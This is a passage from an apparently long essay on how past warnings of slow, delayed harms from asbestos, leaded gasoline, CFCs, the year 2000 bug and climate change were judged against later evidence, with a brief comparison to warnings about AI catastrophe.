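Newhouse and Thompson observed that the delay was longest where the exposure was probably lowest. A simpler explanation for part of the difference is that the neighbours were on average 14 years younger than the factory workers when they first encountered asbestos.

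When a disease takes years to appear, a dangerous trade looks safe while it is growing, because most of its workers are too new to have fallen ill. If Merewether had examined only people with less than five years' service, who were most of the workforce, he would have found no definite cases. During the Second World War, researchers in the United States examined 1,074 men who covered ships' pipes with asbestos, found three cases of asbestosis and concluded that the work was not dangerous. *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* points out that most of the men had been doing the work for under five years. The three men with asbestosis had all been doing it for more than 20 years.

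Latency also means that deaths continue long after governments act. Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999 and still has about 5,000 asbestos-related deaths a year. The World Health Organization attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year worldwide to workplace exposure to asbestos.

More than 50 countries have banned asbestos, including all EU members. Russia, China and Kazakhstan still mine it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a broad ban in 1989, but a federal appeals court overturned most of it in 1991. In 2024 the agency banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type that American companies still imported. Chemical companies challenged the new rule as too strict, while unions and health groups challenged it as too weak. In *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026), Judge Kurt Engelhardt dismissed all the challenges on 19 November because none of the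 challengers had shown an injury that entitled them to sue. The ban stands, though the court did not consider whether the EPA had been right to impose it. The lawyer Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, notes that the same court had overturned the earlier ban, and that asbestos already in buildings remains unregulated.

### The deaths at Bayway

People argued about the danger of leaded gasoline to the public almost from the start. In 1921 researchers at General Motors found that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, and filling stations began selling the mixture in 1923. In October 1924 workers at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey, which made the additive, began to hallucinate and have convulsions. Five died and about 35 others became seriously ill. New York City and several other places banned the fuel.

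These deaths provided little direct evidence about the risk to drivers and pedestrians. The workers had absorbed concentrated tetraethyl lead through their skin and lungs. A gallon of gasoline contained less than a teaspoon of it, and the engine turned most of that into other lead compounds, which left the exhaust as fine dust. Predicting harm to the public from the Bayway deaths therefore meant extrapolating from a large dose of tetraethyl lead to tiny doses of these other compounds, breathed over a lifetime.

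On 20 May 1925 the US Surgeon General brought the two sides together for a conference in Washington. An executive of the Ethyl Corporation called the additive it sold an apparent gift of God. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading expert on industrial poisons, replied from long experience of lead factories that lead was a slow, cumulative poison. Wherever people used it, she said, some of them sooner or later fell ill, even under strict supervision. She added that an employer might control the dust inside a factory, but nobody could control it outdoors. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, thought the danger would grow so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the public or the government noticed.

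The Surgeon General appointed a committee, which had about seven months to investigate. Its researchers examined 252 men in Ohio. They included drivers and garage workers who had used leaded fuel for around two years, similar men who had not used it, and workers in trades known for lead exposure. The researchers found no clear case of poisoning from the fuel. In January 1926 the committee reported that there were at present no good grounds for prohibiting it, provided that the industry followed safety rules.

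The committee members knew that two years could show little. They warned that wider use might create conditions very different from those they had studied, and that longer exposure might cause less obvious chronic disease. They asked the government to continue the research, but it left nearly all of the work to the industry. In 1959 another Surgeon General's committee regretted that nobody in the Public Health Service had done the studies.

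### Kehoe's threshold

Most of the research for the next forty years came from Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist at the University of Cincinnati who was also Ethyl's medical adviser. His case for the fuel had four parts:

1. Lead occurs naturally in soil, food and water, so everyone absorbs some.
2. The body can cope with it, because people excrete about as much as they take in.
3. Lead does no harm below a certain level in the blood, which he put at about 80 micrograms per decilitre.
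4. The general public is well below that level.

Robert Kehoe found lead in the bodies of people who had never worked with it, including farmers in a remote part of Mexico. In a series of experiments, volunteers ate or inhaled known amounts of lead, and he measured how much they excreted. He also examined many workers and found no classic lead poisoning in those whose blood lead was below his threshold. He told the 1925 conference that the industry would give up the lead additive if anyone could show that it was an actual hazard. Until then, in his view, fear of a possible hazard was no reason to abandon a useful product.

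The second part contains a mistake, because the balance Kehoe measured can occur with any amount of stored lead, including a harmful one. Suppose a person excretes a fixed fraction *k* of the lead in the body each day. With a daily intake *I*, the amount in the body settles at *B* = *I*/*k*, where intake and excretion are equal. If the intake doubles, *B* doubles too, and intake and excretion balance again.

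His threshold had a different weakness. He had looked for colic, paralysis and other signs a doctor could recognise, mainly in adult men, so he could not tell whether smaller amounts of lead affected how children learned.

### Patterson's clean laboratory

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology with no particular interest in medicine, refuted the first part of the argument. He had used lead isotopes in meteorites to calculate the age of the Earth, about 4.55 billion years. This required measuring tiny quantities of lead, and he found that lead from the air, the water and his own equipment was contaminating his samples. He built an exceptionally clean laboratory to keep it out. Few earlier researchers had taken such precautions, so many published measurements of "natural" lead were partly measurements of contamination.

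In *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man* (1965), Patterson used the composition of rocks, water and living things to estimate how much lead people's bodies contained before smelting began. A typical American had about 25 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, and he calculated that the natural level was about a hundredth of that. Kehoe had measured typical levels and called them natural, but by the 1960s nobody free of industrial lead was left to serve as a control.

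Kehoe's and Patterson's figures could both be accurate and still lead to very different conclusions. Kehoe considered the typical American safe because they had only about a third of the lead that caused obvious poisoning. Patterson compared the same person's lead with the natural amount and put it at a hundred times as much. It would be surprising if lead had no effect over most of the range between the natural amount and the amount that caused obvious poisoning.

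Patterson's estimate depended on many assumptions, so he looked for a direct record. He and two colleagues cut ice from Greenland and Antarctica and measured the lead in layers of known age. In 1969 they reported that Greenland snow from 1965 contained more than 200 times as much lead as ice from about 800 BC, with the steepest rise after 1940. This established that people had spread lead across the hemisphere, but not that the lead was hurting anyone.

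### Children's teeth

Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist and paediatrician, wanted to know whether lead affected children who seemed healthy. A blood test mostly reflects exposure over the previous few weeks, but teeth store lead for years, so he asked schoolchildren in two towns near Boston for the baby teeth they shed.

In *Deficits in Psychologic and Classroom Performance of Children with Elevated Dentine Lead Levels* (1979), Needleman and colleagues compared 58 children whose teeth had a lot of lead with 100 whose teeth had little. None had been diagnosed with lead poisoning. The high-lead group scored about 4.5 points lower on an IQ test and did worse on tests of attention and language. Teachers who did not know the children's lead levels had also rated the classroom behaviour of 2,146 children. The more lead a child's teeth contained, the more often the teacher described the child as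 distractible, disorganised or unable to follow directions.

A gap of 4.5 IQ points would hardly be noticeable in one child, but it matters more across a population. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3 percent of people score below 70. If everyone lost 4.5 points, that share would nearly double, to about 4.5 percent.

Fisher's objection to the smoking studies was a much bigger problem here. Children exposed to more lead often come from poorer homes, and poverty can also lower test scores. Cornfield's reasoning does little to answer the objection, because even a weak hidden cause can produce a small difference. Needleman's group had considered 39 other characteristics of the children and their families, and said none explained the gap. Critics replied that the adjustments were inadequate. Two of them later accused Needleman of misconduct, but investigations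 found errors and no fraud, and a reanalysis still found the link between lead and lower scores.

One study of 158 children could not have settled the question anyway. Later researchers measured children's lead levels from infancy and tested them years afterwards, which made it less likely that the link arose because slower children swallowed more dust. Low doses also impaired learning in experiments on monkeys, where the researchers decided which infants received lead. *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* (Lanphear et al., 2005) combined seven studies that had followed a total of 1,333 children over time. A rise in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre was associated with a loss of 3.9 IQ points, and a further rise from 10 to 20 with a loss of another 1.9. Kehoe's threshold implied no effect in either range, but the damage per microgram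 was greatest at the lowest levels.

### Taking the lead out

The American phase-out began before most of this evidence existed. Carmakers wanted to fit catalytic converters to reduce other pollution, and lead ruins them, so new cars from 1975 generally needed unleaded fuel. Separately, in 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in their gasoline to protect health. Ethyl sued, arguing that the agency had to prove actual harm. In 1976, three years before Needleman published his results, a federal appeals court narrowly ruled against the company. The law let the agency act when a fuel additive would "endanger" the public, and the judges held that a significant risk of harm met that standard. The ruling reversed the burden of proof that Kehoe had defended for half a century.

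Between 1976 and 1980 the average American's blood lead fell by 37 percent, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre, closely following the decline in leaded gasoline. By 1991 it was below 3. Food companies had also stopped sealing cans with lead solder, which explains part of the fall. The United States banned leaded fuel for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

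McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (2022) that Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points to lead. The average loss was 2.6 points per person, and nearly six for people born in the late 1960s. The researchers reconstructed each generation's blood lead from surveys and gasoline use, then applied the relation between lead and IQ found in other studies, rather than measuring each person's loss. If that relation were somewhat weaker, the total would be considerably lower, but the loss would disappear only if lead did not lower IQ at all.

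Merewether's X-rays and the deaths at Bayway showed from the beginning that asbestos and lead harmed workers. At first, people could only infer the harm to the public. Hardly anyone did so for asbestos, and people living near the mines and factories learned of their risk from the first cases of cancer. For lead, Hamilton and Henderson correctly inferred the harm in 1925, decades before anyone could measure it. Their task was easier because physicians had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and the main uncertainty was the dose. They were also reasoning from severe harm in a few people to milder harm in many, whereas people who warn of an AI catastrophe have to reason from small incidents to a harm much greater than any that AI has yet caused.

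## Laboratory chemistry before the damage: CFCs and the ozone layer

Unlike Hamilton and Henderson, who could point to poisoned workers, the chemists who warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1974 had no victims to cite.

CFCs were considered unusually safe because they were neither flammable nor toxic, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators and as propellants in spray cans. By 1968 companies were selling 2.3 billion of these cans a year, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*. Scientists warned that CFCs would destroy ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule. Most ozone is in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 30 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

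### The argument of 1974

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, wanted to know what eventually happened to CFCs. Other researchers had found that the air contained about as much of the two main kinds as industry had ever made, so nothing seemed to be removing them. Molina and Rowland's argument, published in *Nature* that June, went as follows:

1. CFCs survive in the lower atmosphere. They barely dissolve in water, so rain and oceans do not remove them. They do not react with the substances that break down most other gases, and the sunlight that reaches the lower air passes straight through them.
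2. Over decades they drift upwards. Above about 20 kilometres they meet ultraviolet light of shorter wavelengths, which splits off a chlorine atom: CF₂Cl₂ + light → CF₂Cl + Cl.
3. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The resulting chlorine monoxide meets one of the single oxygen atoms that sunlight produces at that height: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.
5. The chlorine atom is now free to attack again. The net result of steps 3 and 4 is O₃ + O → 2O₂.

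A small amount of chlorine can destroy a lot of ozone because chlorine is a catalyst, meaning that it speeds up the reaction without being used up. Lecture notes from Columbia University give a figure of about 10,000 ozone molecules destroyed per chlorine atom, while the US Environmental Protection Agency gives more than 100,000. The cycle pauses when chlorine reacts with methane to form hydrogen chloride, which does not destroy ozone, but another reaction can free the chlorine again.

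Molina and Rowland then calculated that if production stayed at its 1972 level, CFCs would eventually release chlorine about as fast as natural sources supplied the nitrogen oxides already known to destroy ozone. Chlorine monoxide also reacted with oxygen atoms six times as fast as the corresponding nitrogen compound.

They also expected a long delay between the release of CFCs and their full effect on ozone. CFCs would last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere, and at constant production their concentration would climb to 10 to 30 times the level of the early 1970s. Any ozone loss would keep growing for some time after people noticed it, because CFCs already released would still be rising into the stratosphere, so waiting for visible harm meant accepting much more of it later, as with asbestos.

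The predicted harm was an extrapolation, but researchers could test most of the steps behind it separately. Within about three years, measurements from balloon flights had shown that CFCs became scarcer with height much as the theory predicted, and that the stratosphere contained chlorine monoxide. Researchers were still uncertain how much ozone would disappear.

### Ten years of changing estimates

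Scientists calculated the eventual ozone loss by putting dozens of reactions into a computer model and holding CFC releases constant. The US National Academy of Sciences reviewed the results four times.

| Year | Source | Eventual loss of ozone, global average |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Rowland and Molina | 7–13% |
| 1976 | National Academy of Sciences | about 7%, with a range of 2–20% |
| 1979 | National Academy of Sciences | about 16% |
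| 1982 | National Academy of Sciences | 5–9% |
| 1984 | National Academy of Sciences | 2–4% |

Most of the changes came from new laboratory measurements. In 1976 Rowland and Molina themselves pointed out that chlorine monoxide could combine with nitrogen dioxide to form chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂), which holds chlorine in a harmless form, and the estimates fell. The next year, chemists found that a reaction involving hydrogen and nitrogen compounds ran many times faster than they had thought. This meant it produced more of the substance that frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride, so the estimates rose. Further measurements lowered them again.

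The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries did the same, but sales for refrigeration, foam and solvents kept growing. By 1984 the expected ozone loss was about a fifth of the 1979 figure, and someone who followed only that number could reasonably have concluded that the warning was turning out to be a false alarm.

All these estimates, including those from the later models, left out reactions on the surfaces of particles in the stratosphere. Molina and Rowland had considered only reactions between gases, and had written that almost nothing was known about how chlorine behaved on those surfaces.

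### The hole over Antarctica

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported measurements from Halley Bay, where the survey had recorded ozone since the 1950s. By 1984 the average thickness of the ozone layer there in October had fallen by about a third, from about 300 Dobson units in earlier decades to about 200. One hundred Dobson units of ozone would form a layer one millimetre deep if brought down to the ground.

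An American satellite had also recorded the low values, but the software flagged them as probable errors, and NASA's scientists were still checking them when Farman's group published.

No existing model produced a loss this large. Single oxygen atoms are scarce in the lower stratosphere, especially when the sun is low, so step 4 of the original cycle runs too slowly there. In 1986 Susan Solomon, Rowland and two colleagues proposed that clouds were responsible. With later work by Molina and others on the second half of the process, the explanation became:

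1. In the dark Antarctic winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex isolates the air over the continent. The air becomes cold enough for thin clouds to form in the stratosphere.
2. On the cloud particles, the two harmless stores of chlorine react with each other: HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃. The nitric acid stays in the particles, which removes the nitrogen that could lock the chlorine up again.
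3. When the sun returns in spring, light splits the chlorine molecules: Cl₂ + light → 2Cl.
4. Each chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule and becomes ClO, as before.
5. Two ClO molecules join to form Cl₂O₂, which light breaks apart: Cl₂O₂ + light → 2Cl + O₂.

The net result is 2O₃ → 3O₂, and the reactions require no single oxygen atoms. Chlorine nitrate, which had lowered the estimates in 1976, was one of the reactants.

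The CFC explanation had two rivals. Some meteorologists thought that changing winds were lifting air with little ozone into the region. Others blamed nitrogen compounds created by a peak in solar activity. The predictions differed, since only the CFC explanation required large amounts of chlorine monoxide inside the vortex, and the solar explanation required high levels of nitrogen oxides.

In August and September 1987, NASA and its partners sent two aircraft into the region from Punta Arenas in Chile. One, a converted spy plane, carried an instrument built by James Anderson's group at Harvard to measure chlorine monoxide. Inside the vortex it measured more than a hundred times the usual amount, and nitrogen oxides were scarce. In late August, ozone there was still close to normal. By mid-September, ozone fell steeply wherever chlorine monoxide rose, even in small patches along the flight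 path. Changing winds could have produced low ozone, but they could not explain why chlorine monoxide rose before ozone fell or why the two matched so closely.

Molina and Rowland were right that CFCs would destroy ozone, but they did not foresee the severe loss over Antarctica. More than half the ozone there disappeared each October in the worst years, while the loss outside the polar regions reached only a few percent before controls took effect. The shrinking estimates of the early 1980s were a poor guide to the danger because better data on known reactions could not reveal a missing one. Such an omission can also make a forecast too alarming, so the ozone case does not show that theoretical warnings usually underestimate the danger.

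### DuPont and the Montreal Protocol

DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, argued throughout the 1970s that the theory was unproven. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by depleting ozone. It then helped lead an industry alliance against further regulation, and around 1980 it cut back its search for substitutes. In 1986, when new international controls looked likely, the company accepted a limit on growth.

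Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, the same day as one of the most revealing flights from Punta Arenas, so the delegates did not have that flight's results. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that they had deliberately set the Antarctic hole aside because scientists could not yet explain it. The delegates relied on the theory and the models, and agreed to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century because any cut would take a long time to help.

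DuPont still did not think more was necessary. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three US senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic reductions. On 15 March a panel of more than 100 scientists reported that ozone had already declined over the northern mid-latitudes, where most Americans and Europeans live. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

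The timing suggests that the evidence influenced DuPont, which had promised in 1975 to respond to it. The company also had commercial reasons. CFCs made up only about 2 percent of its revenue, the Protocol was going to shrink the market anyway, and a company with a large research department could expect to profit from selling substitutes. Its behaviour is therefore weak evidence about how a company would respond if most of its income depended on the dangerous product.

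The original Protocol only halved production, so chlorine would have continued to accumulate. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 required rich countries to end CFC production by 1996. Developing countries ended theirs by 2010, with money from a common fund. Every country has ratified the treaty. The Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that administers it, says countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances.

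### The world avoided

Scientists have used models to estimate what would have happened without the Protocol. In the best-known of these "world avoided" simulations, published in 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues let CFCs and similar chemicals grow by 3 percent a year. The simulated world had lost 17 percent of its ozone by 2020, compared with 1980, and 67 percent by 2065. Ultraviolet light strong enough to burn skin more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer. In the 2050s the air above the tropics became cold enough for the kind of ozone destruction seen over Antarctica, and ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere collapsed.

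The simulation's growth rate of 3 percent a year, which doubles production about every 23 years, was modest by past standards, since American fluorocarbon production had risen by 8.7 percent a year in the 1960s. But the simulation also assumes that everyone would keep using CFCs for decades while sunburn and skin cancer became much more common. Without the Protocol, countries would more likely have agreed to a similar treaty later. The 67 percent figure describes what CFCs could have done, and the treaty probably prevented less harm than that.

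Simulations over shorter periods depend less on such assumptions. Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues calculated in 2015 that without the Protocol the Antarctic hole would have been 40 percent larger by 2013, and that a hole would have opened over the Arctic in the cold spring of 2011.

### Recovery

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme publish a scientific assessment every four years. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* summarises the 2022 edition, which projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

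The ozone hole's size varies so much from year to year that a single year shows little about the trend. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades. WMO (2026) reported that at its worst it was missing 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. But the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years, which NOAA (2026), the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, attributed to an unusually strong polar vortex. Newman estimated that the hole would have been 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres larger if the air had contained as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000.

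*Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) examined how ozone had changed at each height and in each month to distinguish the effect of falling CFC levels from natural variation, such as weather. The two should produce different patterns. The study found the pattern expected from falling CFC levels and concluded with 95 percent confidence that the decline in ozone-depleting substances was the main cause of the recovery.

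Some of those substances are still escaping. The Protocol exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because its drafters assumed that only 0.5 percent would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that about 3.6 percent does. They also found that this use had grown by 163 percent since 2000, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). At current rates, the leaks could delay recovery in the mid-latitudes by about seven years, to 2073. That date is much later than 2040, apparently because it marks when the chemicals return to their 1980 level. Ozone itself should recover sooner, because carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere, which slows ozone destruction.

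### The preparedness paradox

Few people now worry about the ozone layer, and some remember its depletion as a scare that passed. This is an example of the preparedness paradox, in which a warning that led people to prevent harm can later look like a false alarm.

Likelihood ratios illustrate the problem. Suppose a warning is as likely to be true as false. If it is true and nobody acts, harm follows nine times out of ten, and if it is false there is no harm. When nobody acts and nothing happens, the odds that the warning was true fall from even to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9 percent. Now suppose that people do act, and that their measures cut the chance of harm from a true warning to one in twenty. If nothing happens, the odds are 0.95 to 1, or about 49 percent. People have learned almost nothing from the lack of harm about whether the warning was true, which also makes it hard for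 anyone counting past alarms to classify such cases.

People whose warnings were wrong can use the paradox just as well, because they can always say that the precautions worked. Checking that claim requires independent evidence, which can come from several sources.

When a predicted catastrophe doesn't happen, a tested mechanism is one kind of evidence that the warning was correct. If experiments show how the harm would arise, its absence needs an explanation. Damage that had already begun when people acted is stronger evidence, particularly if it then slowed or reversed. The most direct evidence comes from places that did not act, provided they were otherwise similar and did not benefit from precautions elsewhere.

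Two kinds of evidence strongly support the ozone warning. Research flights in 1987 confirmed the mechanism, and ozone was falling before the controls and began to recover after them. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty, but one violation came close to an experiment. After 2012, the worldwide decline in the concentration of one banned CFC slowed by about half. Researchers traced much of the new pollution to eastern China. The decline sped up again once those emissions fell, which shows that concentrations depended on whether people obeyed the ban.

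### The year 2000 bug

The year 2000 computer bug is much harder to classify. To save memory, programmers had often stored years as two digits, so that 1965 became 65. In 2000, a program that subtracted 65 from 00 to find someone's age would get −65. Experts warned of errors in bills, pensions and medical records, and some people expected power cuts, bank failures and worse. Companies and governments spent several years correcting their software. The consulting firm Gartner put the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $600 billion. Very little went wrong on 1 January.

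On one reading, the repairs worked. The mechanism was beyond dispute, since engineers could set a computer's clock forward and watch the program fail. Some systems failed before 2000. In 1997 a grocery store in Michigan sued its supplier because its tills crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. The repairs missed other faults, including one that made a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculate mothers' ages and give more than 150 pregnant women the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer who worked on the problem, has argued that there would have been many more failures if people had not fixed the faults first.

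On the other view, most of the money was wasted. The Australian economist John Quiggin pointed to countries and organisations that had done little and still had few serious problems. Italy, Russia and South Korea spent far less than the United States or Britain, and many small businesses and schools hardly prepared. If the bug had been able to shut down a modern economy, some of these places should have suffered badly.

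The comparison is imperfect because countries that started late could install corrected versions of American software, and some depended less on computers. Many organisations could also repair a fault within a few days. These points explain part of the difference, but the speed of repair also supports Quiggin, because a fault that people can fix quickly does not justify checking every system beforehand.

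Both readings can be right if they refer to different warnings. It was true that uncorrected programs would make errors, and there is good evidence that repairs to large billing and benefits systems prevented harm. The warning that essential services would collapse has much less support, because they kept running in places that had barely prepared.

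## Model projections checked against temperature: climate change

Scientists have been calculating the size of global warming since the nineteenth century, and many of them gave temperatures for particular years. Researchers can now compare those figures with thermometer records, although global warming, unlike the year 2000 bug, has no single date on which to check the warnings.

### Early estimates

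In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius wanted to explain the ice ages. Carbon dioxide lets sunlight through but absorbs heat rising from the ground, and in *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air* he worked out by hand how changing the amount in the air would affect temperature. He calculated that doubling it would warm the surface by about 5°C near the equator and 6°C at high latitudes. He also noticed that multiplying the amount by a given factor adds about the same warming whatever the starting level, a rule that climate scientists still use.

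Arrhenius was not warning anyone. Archer and Pierrehumbert, in *The Sky is Rising!* (2011), say he thought a little warming would do no harm and expected industry to take 1,000 years to double the carbon dioxide in the air (other historians say 3,000).

Guy Callendar, a British steam engineer, studied the climate in his spare time. He averaged readings from 147 weather stations and found that the world's land had warmed by about 0.3°C in fifty years, which is close to modern estimates, according to Climate Lab Book, a blog by the climate scientist Ed Hawkins. In *The artificial production of carbon dioxide and its influence on temperature* (1938), Callendar attributed about half of this warming, 0.003°C a year, to carbon dioxide from fuel. He was probably too quick to see a human cause, since Archer and Pierrehumbert write that the human influence did not stand out from natural variation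 until the 1970s. Most scientists at the time found his argument implausible, according to the American Institute of Physics' *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026).

Callendar expected 0.39°C of warming by the twenty-first century. The World Economic Forum's *The Callendar effect* (2022) compares this with an observed 1.2°C. His forecast was too low mainly because he assumed people would keep burning fuel at the same rate.

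In 1965 scientists advising President Lyndon Johnson wrote in *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment* that humanity was "unwittingly conducting a vast geophysical experiment". They expected carbon dioxide to be about 25 percent above its nineteenth-century level by 2000. Using another researcher's calculations, they estimated that this could warm the surface by 0.6°C to 4°C, depending on how much extra moisture the air held. They thought these figures were probably too high and said that nobody could yet make a useful prediction. By 2000 carbon dioxide had risen by nearly 30 percent and the world had warmed by roughly 0.7°C, near the bottom of the range. As a remedy, they proposed exploring whether to scatter reflective particles on the oceans, at about $500 million a year.

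### Forcing and sensitivity

In July 1979 nine scientists led by Jule Charney, a pioneer of computer weather models, met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, to review carbon dioxide's effect on climate for the US National Academy of Sciences. Their report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, 1979), concentrated on how much the world would warm if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. They did not consider themselves competent to predict how much fuel people would burn.

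The warming that climate models project depends on two quantities, radiative forcing and climate sensitivity. Radiative forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre, that a factor such as extra carbon dioxide causes before the surface has had time to warm. Charney's panel estimated the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide at about 4 watts per square metre and thought this was correct to within 25 percent. The planet then warms until it again gives off as much energy as it absorbs, and climate sensitivity is the total warming this takes after a doubling.

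If *S* is the climate sensitivity, *F* the forcing and *F*₂ the forcing from a doubling, the eventual warming is:

Δ*T* = *S* × *F*/*F*₂

For carbon dioxide alone, *F*/*F*₂ is the number of doublings. The air now contains about 1.5 times as much carbon dioxide as before industrialisation, or roughly 0.6 of a doubling (log₂ 1.5 ≈ 0.6). With a sensitivity of 3°C, that would eventually produce 1.8°C of warming. Other greenhouse gases add to this warming, and aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air, reduce it by reflecting sunlight.

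Sensitivity is much harder to estimate than forcing. If nothing else changed, a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the surface by only about 1.2°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which also traps heat, and clouds change in ways that are difficult to model. The panel estimated the sensitivity at about 3°C, with a probable error of 1.5°C either way. They looked for an overlooked effect that could make the warming negligible and found none.

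They did think the oceans might absorb enough heat to delay the warming by decades. People might then see no clear sign of it until a substantial change was already inevitable, much as with asbestos and CFCs.

The panel's central estimate has held up much better than the early estimates of ozone loss. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, also estimated 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C.

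### Scoring seventeen projections

For *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) searched for papers from before the early 1990s that gave both future temperatures and the carbon dioxide levels used to project them. They found eleven papers with fourteen projections, the oldest from 1970, and added the main projections from the IPCC's first three reports. This sample was much fairer than the lists of coffee houses and trains, because the researchers did not choose papers by how accurate their projections had proved.

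The test period for each projection ran from its publication to 2017, or to the projection's last year if that came sooner. The five oldest projections ended in 2000. A projection counted as a match if the difference between its warming trend and the observed one was small enough to be due to chance, at the usual 95 percent level.

Ten of the seventeen matched. Four projected too much warming, including one by the economist William Nordhaus, and three projected too little.

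The researchers then asked whether the misses came from bad physics or from bad guesses about future pollution. They did not rerun the old models with actual emissions. Instead they calculated how much each model had warmed per unit of forcing, and compared this with the real world's warming per unit of forcing. To express the result in degrees, they multiplied it by 3.7, the forcing they assumed for a doubling:

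implied response = 3.7 × Δ*T*/Δ*F*

On this test, fourteen of the seventeen matched. Two of the others warmed too much for their forcing and one warmed too little.

James Hansen's group at NASA produced five of the seventeen projections, so they were not seventeen independent tests. Gavin Schmidt, one of the four researchers who scored the projections, directed the institute where Hansen had built his models, but the four published their data and code so that others could check the scoring.

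A projection with a wide margin of error can match observations easily, so the researchers also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than predicting no change. The average was 0.69, whether they scored temperature alone or warming per unit of forcing. Allowing for forcing improved some scores and lowered others. Several models from the 1970s projected the right temperatures partly because two errors cancelled out. They ignored the delay in warming caused by the oceans, which made their projections too warm, and left out greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide, which made them too cool.

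The early projections are impressive because the world had cooled slightly since the 1940s, and anyone who extended that trend would have predicted more cooling. The modellers instead used physics to correctly predict warming.

### Hansen's 1988 scenarios

Hansen told a US Senate committee in June 1988 that he was "99 percent confident" that a real warming trend was under way. His group's projections that year covered three scenarios. Greenhouse gases grew quickly in Scenario A and more slowly in Scenario B, which the group called perhaps the most plausible. Scenario C assumed drastic cuts.

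Scenario B projected about 54 percent more warming than occurred up to 2017. The climate scientist John Christy concluded that the model was considerably more sensitive to greenhouse gases than the real atmosphere, as Skeptical Science's *What do we learn from James Hansen's 1988 prediction* recounts. But the forcing in Scenario B also rose 27 percent faster than the actual forcing. The two errors multiply, so the physical part is:

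1.54 ÷ 1.27 ≈ 1.21

Hansen's model therefore warmed about 21 percent too much for a given forcing, and wrong assumptions about pollution account for roughly half of the excess. Christy was right about the direction of the physical error but exaggerated its size. The 21 percent error is small enough to be due to chance, but a real error would make sense because the model had a sensitivity of about 4.2°C, well above Charney's central estimate.

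Most of the forcing error came from methane and from halocarbons, the family of chemicals that includes CFCs. The Montreal Protocol successfully cut CFCs in response to warnings about the ozone layer, which made the climate warning look too alarming.

| Projection | Period scored | Skill: temperature | Skill: warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen, Scenario A | 1988–2017 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
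| Hansen, Scenario B | 1988–2017 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, Scenario C | 1988–2017 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| IPCC, first report | 1990–2017 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| IPCC, second report | 1995–2017 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| IPCC, third report | 2001–2017 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| IPCC, fourth report | 2007–2017 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Scenario C scores badly in the last column because its forcing hardly changed after 2000, while the simulated oceans were still warming in response to earlier forcing. Dividing the warming by such a small change in forcing exaggerates the response. Hausfather and colleagues left the fourth IPCC report out of their count of seventeen because ten years was too short a test. The third report's scores are also very uncertain.

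### Later temperatures and sea level

The IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected about 0.3°C of warming per decade if emissions kept growing as usual. The world warmed by about 0.2°C per decade, but the report had assumed that forcing would rise 55 percent faster than it did. Some newer models use realistic forcing but have implausibly high sensitivity. A researcher writing on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, recommended excluding those models from official projections, and the IPCC gave them less weight in 2021.

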